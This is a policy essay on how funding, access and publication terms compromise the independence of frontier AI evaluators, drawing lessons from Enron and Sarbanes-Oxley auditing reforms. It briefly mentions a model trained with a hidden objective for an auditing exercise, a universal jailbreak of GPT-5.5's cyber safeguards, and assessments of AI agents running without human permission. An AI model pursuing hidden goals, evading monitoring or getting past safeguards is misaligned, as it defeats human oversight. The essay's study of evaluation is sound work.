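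An employer can also test a monitor by secretly changing something and checking whether the monitor reports it. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper that proposes a contract of this kind. In 2025, Anthropic researchers tried something similar by training a model to pursue a hidden objective and asking four teams to investigate it. Three teams found the objective, but the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not. Exercises like this measure how good evaluators are at finding faults and show how much access matters. They are weaker evidence of whether an evaluator would report a real fault against the wishes of a developer it depends on, because in an exercise everyone wants the fault found.

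## Who pays the evaluators

In the Gujarat experiment, audit firms reported more pollution when they were paid from a common pool than when the plants paid them. Frontier AI has no such pool. Developers pay for some outside tests, donors and governments pay for others, and investors finance a few of the companies that do the testing. A payer can influence a result without asking for one, because evaluators usually know which result the payer would prefer. A developer, a charitable foundation and a government prefer different results, so their money may distort testing in different ways.

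### Payment by the developer

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work as an embedded evaluator. When Anthropic announced the deal in September 2026, it said each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Outsiders can't tell from these investment plans how much Accenture will earn from the contract.

Anthropic and Accenture were already business partners. Anthropic (2025) had announced in December that they were forming a joint business group and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude. They also planned to invest together in a centre inside Accenture to design products built on Claude. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture already has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

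Accenture makes money by helping other companies adopt the models it evaluates, and a damaging report on Claude could cost it more than the evaluation contract. Arthur Andersen's consulting fees from Enron gave that auditor a similar reason to keep quiet. On the day Anthropic announced the deal, more than 100 AI researchers, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on embedded evaluators. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported that the signatories wanted evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with frontier developers. Accenture doesn't meet that condition.

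The best defence of Accenture is its size. It has revenue of about $70 billion a year, so even if it received Anthropic's whole $1 billion in fees, that would be roughly 0.3% of its revenue over the five years. Its many other clients would also be alarmed to learn that it had hidden a danger. Days before the December 2025 deal, it announced a similar business partnership with OpenAI (Constellation Research, *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale*, 2025). It expects to evaluate other developers too. This is DeAngelo's argument for large audit firms, but it is weaker for the managers and staff assigned to Anthropic, who probably depend on that client much more than Accenture as a whole does.

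Anthropic says it is paying directly because the work is urgent, but that in the long run the money should come from pooled or government sources. It had already proposed this in a policy framework in June, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. Anthropic deserves some credit for admitting the weakness of this arrangement, but with five years of investment planned, the temporary solution could last a long time.

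Apollo Research argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should charge for their work. It says it generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price, as clients do in more established industries, until a better mechanism exists. It refuses any payment that depends on the result, and any other grant or investment from an organisation it evaluates. It also keeps staff off an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the company.

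There are good practical reasons for evaluators to charge developers a fixed fee. Underpaid auditors in Gujarat evidently skipped some of their measurements, and when an evaluator works for free, donors have to pay for tests of companies like Anthropic, which investors valued at $965 billion in May 2026. But a fixed fee removes the reason to favour one result only within the current contract. The evaluator may still want the next contract, and Apollo's published rules don't specify whether it could sell Watcher, its monitoring product, to a company it evaluates.

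### FrontierMath and late disclosure

Developers also pay for tests to be created. In November 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems written with more than 60 mathematicians. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, whereas no earlier model had solved more than 2%. Around the same time, Epoch AI added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for supporting the creation of the benchmark.

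OpenAI funded Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, but many of the mathematicians who wrote its problems did not know of the company's involvement. A Stanford doctoral student who contacted six of them wrote in January 2025 that most were unsure they would have taken part if they had known. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, but not to a holdout set kept by Epoch AI. The two organisations agreed verbally that OpenAI would not train its models on this material.

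Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, acknowledged that Epoch had made a mistake. He said that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. Epoch's lead mathematician said he believed OpenAI's score was genuine, but that Epoch couldn't vouch for the score until it had run its own evaluation.

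In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released to the public, and it scored about 10%. OpenAI's December test had used a different version of the model and more computing power, and the set of problems had since changed, so the result doesn't show that OpenAI cheated. But readers who had known in December about the funding and the access would have had reason to ask for an independent result then.

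OpenAI's funding doesn't seem to have made Epoch AI consistently favor OpenAI. Epoch AI's 2026 analysis of hacking ability put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview well ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Much of the damage in 2025 came from keeping the funding secret, and one sentence in the original paper would have disclosed it if the contract had allowed that.

### Donations, and what the donors own

METR's donors include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. METR says it refuses money from AI companies and gifts that employees of frontier companies make or direct. It took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face breach.

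In August 2026 METR announced it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) compares this with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. The increase is probably large, but commitments can cover several years, so doubling the $71 million would not give a reliable estimate of METR's annual income.

An evaluator funded by donations can fall out with a developer and still pay its staff. But METR also gets free tokens from developers, which it uses for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. It could use donations to buy tokens for public models, but not for models that aren't on sale yet. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that refusing payment isn't enough if an unfavourable report could still leave an evaluator without business.

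Some of METR's critics worry that donors who already expect AI to be catastrophic will fund evaluators who agree with them. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into reducing risks from AI.

Other critics make almost the opposite complaint, that donors who own shares in AI companies will want reassuring results. In September 2026 the writer Kevin Bass claimed that METR ultimately relies on Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook whose Anthropic shares help fund the foundations he supports. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* covered the claim without verifying it. The article cites Forbes, which reported that Moskovitz and his wife had moved an Anthropic stake into a non-profit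 vehicle, and later estimated the stake at up to 0.8% of the company. A 0.8% stake would be worth about $7.7 billion at the May valuation.

Moskovitz replied that the shares are all in the couple's foundation and bring them no personal benefit. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, one of the two grant-makers Bass named, said his organisation had not received the shares. Neither Coefficient Giving nor Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, appears on METR's public list of supporters, but the list is incomplete and includes pooled funds whose original donors outsiders can't see. David Sacks has also questioned METR's independence because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR responds that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives.

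That answer is true, but it doesn't cover donors who hold shares in AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt also took part. Tallinn is the main funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose recommendations METR credits for some of its money, and Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences. METR's list doesn't give donors' shareholdings, so it doesn't show who still has a stake.

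A stake that benefits only a foundation is still a secondary interest, since the foundation's staff would rather have more money to give away. If a harsh report took 5% off Anthropic's value, a 0.8% stake would lose nearly $400 million, more than five times what METR raised in six months. This could affect METR's findings only if a donor pressured METR or METR's staff worried about what donors wanted, and there is no public evidence of either. METR has also criticised Anthropic publicly, for example when it found the evidence in the company's February risk report inadequate.

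It would be sensible to publish these financial stakes. METR promises to disclose in its reports any conflicts it can't remove, and could do the same for its large donors' conflicts. The AEF-1 standard, which several evaluators have adopted, doesn't require such disclosure, according to *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026).

### Government budgets

Taxpayers fund UK AISI, which grew out of a taskforce that the British government set up in 2023 with £100 million, so its staff don't need a developer's fee or a donor's approval. Public money also goes to private evaluators such as METR. UK AISI is one of METR's donors, and the European AI Office pays it for technical help with assessing the risk of losing control of AI.

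Public funding did not give UK AISI authority over GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. Its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past the model's safeguards against harmful cyber requests. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, but UK AISI could not properly check the final version of the safeguards. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out that OpenAI had no obligation to follow the institute's advice.

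Government funding can also create conflicts of interest. Britain signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 to explore using their models in public services, and it wants AI companies to invest in the country. Ministers control the institute's budget, and those who hope for a new data centre may not want a public dispute with the company that would use it. The FAA is also publicly funded, and some of its managers sided with Boeing against their own experts.

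### Investors

Some evaluators are companies with shareholders. Vals AI announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026 and has grown from eight employees to about 30 this year, CNBC reports. Its investors will eventually want a return, and AI developers are obvious customers, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with them.

Goodfire's case is more unusual because it is assessing OpenAI's models and has taken investment from Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals. Anthropic invested in April 2025, in a round led by Menlo Ventures, which is also a large investor in Anthropic. Bak-Coleman notes that it is unclear from public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and he leaves open whether Anthropic still holds the stake. If it does, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake but would not rule out the work.

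A rival's stake gives the evaluator a reason to be too harsh or to let confidential information reach its investor. There is no evidence that Goodfire has done either. But OpenAI could cite the investment to dismiss an unfavourable report, and outsiders would struggle to judge whether the dismissal was fair.

Goodfire's commercial interests may also push the other way. It is using its own platform to help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, and IT Pro quotes OpenAI as saying that the "primary audience" is OpenAI's own researchers. This resembles a supplier's work for a customer, although Goodfire will also publish its findings. If the researchers like the platform, OpenAI could become a valuable long-term client.

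### Pooled funds and levies

The simplest way to weaken the link between a developer and its evaluator is to put a third party between them. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a common fund, with each large company contributing 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At 2025 spending levels, this would be roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, which the paper compares to the average audit fee of a large American company. The fund would choose and pay the evaluators, and an independent non-profit would run it, partly to avoid antitrust problems when competitors pool their money. An evaluator that worked with a single company would have to move on after a set period.

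The main objection is that the companies would still supply most of the money. They compete with each other, but they probably all prefer quick tests that don't delay releases. Any of them could also leave a voluntary fund after a bad report. Capital spending is an awkward basis for the contributions too, because a developer that rents its computing power from a cloud company might pay very little even if it trained some of the most dangerous models.

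If the law required AI companies to pay a levy for evaluations, they could not withdraw their funding. Drug companies have paid similar fees to the FDA since 1992. They now pay more than $4 million for the review of a full new drug application, whatever the agency decides. These fees cover about two-thirds of the FDA's spending on human drugs. Critics object that this makes the agency dependent on the industry as a whole, especially since it negotiates the terms with drug companies every five years. An AI levy would carry the same risk, though a legislature willing to pass one could reduce it by setting the rate itself.

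### Insurers and neutral bodies

Several American bills would have governments license independent verification organisations, private bodies that check developers against set safety outcomes. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, the non-profit that promotes this approach, told CNBC that without government oversight evaluators could start "rubber-stamping" to keep developers' business. But under most of these proposals, developers would still choose and pay their verifier. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that a licence doesn't remove that conflict, and proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. Because an insurer has to pay for the damage, it has a reason to find out how dangerous a model is and to avoid being too lenient.

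Having insurers pay for testing is the only proposal here that gives the payer a reason to want an accurate answer, but only about losses the insurer would cover. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, and the policy pays out at most $1 billion. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the insurer's share is only $1 million, so it has little reason to spend more than that on preventing the disaster. Koivula and Tlaie add that AI risks are global and could hit many policyholders at once, which makes them much harder to insure than car accidents. They think strong liability laws would have to come first.

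A neutral body could also assign evaluators to developers without changing who pays. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would choose which credit rating agency gave the first rating to certain complex debts, so that issuers could no longer shop around for a favorable one. The final law replaced the board with a study, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never created the board. Opponents argued that agencies with a guaranteed share of the work would have less reason to do it well.

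Assignment raises an additional security problem for AI, because a developer would have to show unreleased models to an evaluator it had not chosen. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but a developer could reasonably insist on strict security checks before accepting any assigned evaluator. The neutral body would then have to make sure developers didn't use those checks to exclude evaluators they disliked.

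## How financial auditing was reformed after Enron

Companies choose and pay their own financial auditors, which creates the same basic conflict of interest that many AI evaluators have. After the energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001, the US Congress let companies go on choosing and paying their auditors under stricter rules, rather than having a neutral body assign them. Researchers have had more than twenty years to measure the effects of those rules.

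### How Arthur Andersen came to approve Enron's accounts

Enron kept debts and losses out of its accounts by moving them into partnerships, some of which its finance chief, Andrew Fastow, ran for profit. The accounting rules of the time let a company leave out such a partnership if outside investors controlled it and supplied at least 3% of its capital. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, let it leave out at least one important partnership that failed this test, though Andersen later said Enron had withheld information. In November 2001 Enron corrected its accounts and cut its reported profits for 1997 to 2000 by almost $600 million. It filed for bankruptcy weeks later.

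Andersen had several warnings about Enron. According to The Globalist's *Enron Engulfs America*, Andersen had proposed corrections to the 1997 accounts that came to nearly half of Enron's net income, but classed them as immaterial and signed the accounts without them. Fox News (2015) reported that in February 2001 Andersen's staff discussed Fastow's conflicts of interest and his income from a partnership, estimated that Enron's fees could reach $100 million a year, and decided that they could manage the risk of keeping the client. Soon afterwards Enron complained about Carl Bass, an Andersen accounting specialist who had objected to some of Enron's methods, and Andersen took him off Enron's work.

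In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for consulting. Rick Antle, an accounting professor at Yale, told the Los Angeles Times (2002) that there was not yet enough information to tell whether the high fees had influenced Andersen's judgement. The documents show that Andersen weighed the fees and the risks together, which is a problem in itself, but they do not prove that the fees determined its judgement.

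The $52 million was only about 0.6% of Andersen's worldwide revenue. Andersen also had many other clients to lose, which makes Accenture's size less reassuring as a defence of its work for Anthropic. The Washington Times' *Arthur Andersen* recounts that the firm gave up its licences to practise in the United States after a jury convicted it of obstructing justice in 2002, and that the Supreme Court overturned the verdict too late to save it. According to the Levin Center's *Congress and the Enron Scandal*, 28,000 people lost their jobs when the firm collapsed. Andersen had far more to lose from exposure than from dropping Enron, but the people who managed the Enron account evidently did not expect to be exposed.

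### What Congress changed, and what it left alone

In July 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, *Public Law 107–204* (2002). Each of its main changes to auditing dealt with a different pressure on the auditor.

| Change | Conflict it addresses | What it left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors may not sell an audit client eight kinds of service, including bookkeeping, financial computer systems and internal audit | Checking your own work, and fear of losing consulting fees | Tax advice and other services, if the client's audit committee approves them |
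| The lead partner and the reviewing partner must hand over after five years | Familiarity | The same firm can stay indefinitely |
| A firm may not audit a company whose chief executive or top finance officers worked on its audit in the past year | Leniency towards a possible future employer | More junior jobs, and any job after a year |
| Independent directors on an audit committee hire, pay and oversee the auditor | Managers' power to get rid of an auditor who objects | The directors belong to the client's board, and the client pays |
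| A public board inspects audit firms and can punish them | Little chance that anyone will expose a bad audit | The board doesn't choose who audits whom |

Of the reforms, the audit committee does the most to separate the auditor from the people it judges. Committee members may not take consulting fees from the company, and the company must pay the auditor whatever fee the committee sets. But an auditor who wants to keep the contract still has to please someone at the client, and directors may not welcome a report that lowers the share price.

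The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is better protected from conflicts of interest. Listed companies fund it through a levy proportional to their market value, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, approves its budget. Only two of its five board members may be or have been certified accountants. Under the amended *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, the PCAOB inspects a firm every year if it audits more than 100 listed companies, and at least every three years otherwise. It keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months, which gives the firm a reason to act but leaves investors uninformed.

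Congress also required chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' reports personally, and prohibited them from misleading auditors. It ordered a study of whether companies should have to change audit firms periodically, but did not require them to.

### What the reforms achieved

The evidence is strongest for inspections. In *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, DeFond and Lennox (2015) studied audits of internal controls, the procedures a company uses to prevent errors and fraud in its accounts. The number of faults the PCAOB finds varies between audit firms and from year to year. The published version used both kinds of variation and adjusted for firm and year, so a firm that was always stricter would not distort the result. After inspectors found more faults, auditors more often reported that a client's controls were inadequate, and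 these reports were warranted.

Audit fees rose too. An auditor who charges more and issues adverse opinions is more likely to lose the client, so these firms improved against their short-term commercial interest. According to the same study's introduction, American companies seldom changed auditor after a bad inspection report. The pressure to improve therefore probably came from the regulator rather than from clients.

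Some foreign governments kept the PCAOB's inspectors out, which created a comparison group. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (2016) studied the auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. Auditors the PCAOB could inspect reported more weaknesses in their clients' controls than those it could not, and issued more "going concern" opinions, which warn that a company may not survive. Their clients also manipulated reported earnings less. The two groups had not differed before inspections began.

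However, going-concern opinions may be a poor measure of audit quality. Aobdia's *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality* used the PCAOB's records of individual audits and found that audits with these opinions had more faults, perhaps because some auditors use the warning as a disclaimer. The foreign study's other two measures do not have this problem.

Inspectors still find faults in many audits. PCAOB staff reported that in 39% of the audits they inspected in 2024, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion, down from 46% the year before. For the four largest firms, the figure fell from 26% to 20%. *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* (Cohn, 2026) describes better results for the six largest firms in the inspection reports published in August 2026. These rates do not represent all audits, because inspectors pick many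 of the riskier ones. NACD, an American association of company directors, points out that firms rarely have to change their opinions when they fix such faults. An audit with too little evidence can still reach the right opinion, just as a weak dangerous capability test can correctly indicate that a model is safe.

The case for banning auditors from consulting for the companies they audit is weaker than Enron made it seem. Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson (2002) found that companies were more likely to just meet or beat analysts' profit forecasts if they spent relatively more on consulting from their auditors, a sign that managers may have adjusted the figures. Other researchers found that this result depended heavily on how they measured fees and earnings. William Kinney, Zoe-Vonna Palmrose and Susan Scholz (2004) used fees from 1995 to 2000 to compare companies that later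 had to correct their accounts with others that did not. They found no consistent link between corrections and spending on internal audit or financial computer systems, two of the services Congress had banned. Companies that bought more tax advice from their auditors made fewer corrections. The ban may still be worth having, because investors have more reason to believe an auditor that isn't also the company's consultant, but this research doesn't show that it made accounts much more accurate.

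Changing the audit partner seems to help more than changing the audit firm. Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang (2014) studied the corrections that Chinese auditors required before approving accounts, and found that auditors required more of them in a departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. A departing partner has a reason to be careful because a successor will soon read the files.

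Italy has required listed companies to rotate audit firms every nine years since 1975. Mara Cameran and colleagues (2015) found that new Italian auditors worked about 17% more hours in the first year while charging about 16% less, and that the quality of audited earnings was lower in the first three years than later. Another Italian study found that quality improved for clients of smaller audit firms. In a study that Congress ordered, most large American audit firms predicted that rotation would raise first-year costs by more than 20%, though they had an obvious interest in discouraging it. The United States never required firm rotation, and KPMG audited General Electric for more than a century. The European Union has required rotation since 2016, in principle every ten years.

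### KPMG, Wirecard and the PCAOB's retreat

The inspectors created by the reforms became a new target for pressure. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. Some came from former PCAOB employees it had hired, and some from an employee who hoped for a job at the firm. KPMG staff then improved the files before the inspectors arrived. KPMG paid the SEC $50 million in 2019. The waiting period in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act applies to auditors who join a client, but does not cover inspectors who join an audit firm.

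Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion in its accounts probably did not exist. Its auditor, EY, had approved the accounts for about a decade. The money was supposedly in Asian bank accounts controlled by a trustee. The Financial Times reported that for three years EY had relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard without getting confirmation directly from the bank. EY said it was the victim of an elaborate fraud. Journalists and short sellers had questioned the company for years. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of major companies.

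Wirecard was not subject to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, so its collapse does not directly test the American reforms. But by then EU law had similar limits on consulting by auditors, and Germany let companies keep the same auditor for up to 20 years if they invited competing bids. Formal independence did not make EY, Wirecard's auditor, do a basic check. An AI evaluator that accepts test scores or transcripts from a developer is in a similar position, as METR partly was with GPT-5.6 Sol.

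*Frontier AI Auditing* concludes that financial audits have a weak record of catching deliberate fraud, and that the public expects more from them than the "reasonable assurance" auditors promise. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels to tell readers how much an auditor took on trust. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the developer only at the highest level, and the paper considers the top two levels not yet feasible. Labelling audits by level would already be useful, because it would show readers that even a favourable audit of a frontier developer does little to rule out fraud.

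The PCAOB has also begun to loosen its own rules. Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* reports that in June 2026 the board proposed dropping a requirement that the largest firms have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls. Vien's *PCAOB approves modernized inspections* reports that the SEC approved changes to the same rule on 2 November, and that the PCAOB's chair wants inspectors to look less at individual audits and more at firms' systems. *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reported a plan to close the office that represents investors.

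There may be good reasons to inspect systems, and Mondaq's *The SEC's Mixed Message* (2026) reports that the SEC created a new unit in August to pursue misconduct by accountants and auditors. But the best studies measured a regime in which inspectors read individual audit files, so their results may not apply to inspections of systems.

### What AI auditing has in December 2026

Congress was repairing an established auditing system. Just before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act passed, the Congressional Research Service (2002) reported that federal law required audits, auditors followed generally accepted standards, and government agencies and professional bodies regulated them. Frontier AI has only parts of such a system.

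| | Accounting before 2002 | Frontier AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed standards | Detailed rules for accounts and audits | Early standards for evaluators' working conditions and reporting, but none for how safe a model must be |
| A large profession | Hundreds of thousands of licensed accountants | A few specialist groups, some commercial firms and government institutes |
| A legal duty to publish | Listed companies had to publish audited accounts | Limited reporting rules in a few places, and no general duty to publish an independent audit |
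| Liability for false statements | Investors could sue companies and their auditors | General consumer, nuisance and securities law, largely untested on claims about model safety |

Standards are probably the largest gap. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed documents on audits of AI systems and found more than 28 approaches aimed at 33 qualities. Over half the documents did not specify who the auditor should be, and over 66% of the audits were only concepts or proposals.

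Some of the post-Enron reforms could be applied to AI testing without an agreed standard of safety. A regulator or a developer could bar an evaluator from selling other services to the developers it tests, which would only require a list of prohibited services. Accenture, for example, would have to choose between evaluating Anthropic and keeping its other business with Anthropic.

A developer's independent directors could also hire the evaluator and receive its report directly. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can already request outside reviews of risk reports, so letting it choose the evaluator would be a fairly small step. A levy like the PCAOB's could work without agreed standards as well. Personal certification by a chief executive could too, if the law punished false statements and the certified statement were factual, such as "we ran every test listed here on the model we released".

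Mandatory rotation of firms suits frontier AI less well, because there are few evaluators. Forcing a developer to change evaluators may replace an experienced team with one that has never seen the model. Rotating the lead evaluator within a group would be less disruptive, and the Chinese evidence suggests that the handover itself makes people more careful.

Inspection has the best record but is harder to transfer. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a body like the PCAOB that could withdraw an AI auditor's accreditation. Its inspectors could not yet reliably judge whether an evaluator had reached the right conclusion. But PCAOB inspectors mainly check whether the auditor gathered enough evidence, and an AI inspector could similarly start by checking whether the evaluator ran the tests it reported, whether it kept the records, and whether its data came from the model or from the developer. The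 PCAOB would need new powers from Congress to do this. *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement* (Ceresney, June and Flinn, 2026) reports that the PCAOB named one of its enforcement units the Super Intelligence Unit in November, but the PCAOB's legal authority covers only the auditors of listed companies and brokers.

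## Access, publication rights and the cost of criticism

PCAOB inspectors can demand an American audit firm's files even if their last report angered the firm. No AI evaluator has that power over a developer. Even evaluators that take no payment from developers, such as METR, need a developer's permission for their next piece of work. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence and a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

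### How access dependence could soften a report

An evaluator can go easy on a developer without writing anything false. It can agree to a scope that avoids an awkward question, choose milder words, drop a claim that would start an argument, or accept a redaction it could have contested.

*Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026), published in May, assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships with the companies affected its decisions. It let them leave the project without any announcement, set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and tried not to invite comparisons between them. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment. METR stands by the report's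 conclusions.

Dropping weak claims is a normal part of editing, but an evaluator may drop those that would annoy the developer and keep equally weak ones that would please it. The report would then be too favourable even if every sentence in it were true. If the report also avoids comparisons, readers can't tell which of the four companies has the worst controls, and that company has less reason to improve them.

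Evaluators may also soften their criticism for public-spirited reasons. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported on the Hugging Face breach for METR and Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident, and they say this affected how they drafted, edited and redacted it. A conscientious evaluator could find this concern harder to resist than worry about its own access.

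Self-censorship is hard to detect because outsiders can't see what an evaluator chose to leave out. Some evidence comes from how developers treat evaluators who criticise them. In May 2026 METR concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion, and five months later Anthropic gave METR much deeper access. The Hugging Face report embarrassed OpenAI in August, and OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November. So evaluators don't automatically lose access when they criticise a developer. But if evaluators publish only the criticism they expect developers to tolerate, none will lose access, and the record will look the same as if developers tolerated all criticism.

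Another test would be to compare evaluations that needed a developer's permission with those that did not. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluation reports, and METR worked with the developer on 12 of them. The other three cover Chinese models, from DeepSeek and the Qwen family, so any difference in tone might come from the models rather than the access.

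The best test would compare what evaluators tell a developer in private with what they publish, much as Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's files with medical journals. METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies before it published the Frontier Risk Report. For now, only METR and the companies could count the unfavourable findings missing from the public version and check whether favourable findings were kept more often.

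### From confidential pilots to six days at OpenAI

METR carried out its first evaluations, of GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023, under confidentiality agreements. It had no right or duty to tell outsiders what it found, and there was no formal expectation that its findings would affect a release. It could not retrain GPT-4 and never had access to the version that OpenAI released. METR later wrote that nobody should regard these evaluations as audits.

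By October 2025, METR (2025) was interviewing key Anthropic employees and reading unredacted internal material for a review of the company's pilot risk report. But in June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal teams still both had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, as METR disclosed at the top of it. Lawyers can check a report for trade secrets, but it is harder to see why protecting secrets would require approval from the communications team, whose job is the company's public image.

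The four companies in the Frontier Risk Report gave up the right to approve it. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response. But a company could withdraw silently until it had approved the use of its non-public information. Under that rule, a fifth company could have taken part, disliked what METR told it privately and left without readers knowing.

METR and Redwood each had one researcher at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026 to try out embedded evaluation on the company's system for monitoring its agents. According to CNA, the two had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI escorted them on site and lent them devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

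The Hugging Face investigation overlapped with this pilot. OpenAI first invited Wijk and colleagues for two days from the evening of 29 July. They wrote a report and asked how OpenAI had put the data together. OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August to answer their questions and let them run more experiments. They noted in their second report that the data was still incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back again on 15 and 16 August and gave them a fuller set of transcripts. If the investigation had ended on schedule, its conclusions would have rested on worse data. OpenAI deserves credit for extending it, but the researchers had no right to insist on the extra four days.

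OpenAI set the period the evaluators could examine and could redact anything non-public except the broad terms of the work. Their private report contained more than 100 word-for-word extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI let them publish thirty, so they paraphrased some of the others. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI commented on it. Unlike a marked redaction, any softening of the wording is invisible to readers.

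### The argument over editorial control

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence". In October, Reuters cited two unnamed people familiar with the talks as saying that both companies had been seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as recently as 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would take proprietary information to rivals. One source said the measures under discussion included having the developer's staff watch evaluators at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. If that bar applied to whole organisations, METR would have to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI.

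Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text. It said its standard practice is to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

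Reuters had also seen a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. A clause like this gives a developer considerable power, even if it can honestly say that it doesn't control the evaluator's conclusions. If the main evidence for a finding is a confidential monitoring log, the developer can keep the log out of the report and leave the finding without support.

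Anthropic announced its terms in the same week, and Reuters described three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge publicly. The third tier, which includes METR, adds employee-like access. Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

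SecureBio is in the first tier, and Anthropic says it will consider giving it more access and publication rights after its current review. It is reasonable for Anthropic to start cautiously with an evaluator whose handling of secrets it hasn't tested. But SecureBio is now judging Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons while Anthropic decides whether to move it to a higher tier. Anthropic could ease this problem by saying in advance that the decision will depend on how well SecureBio protects information, not on what it concludes.

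### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October, while developers and evaluators were negotiating these terms, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation.

In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says OpenAI told him, without giving details or putting anything in writing, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his warnings that developers were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual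 property, which he denies.

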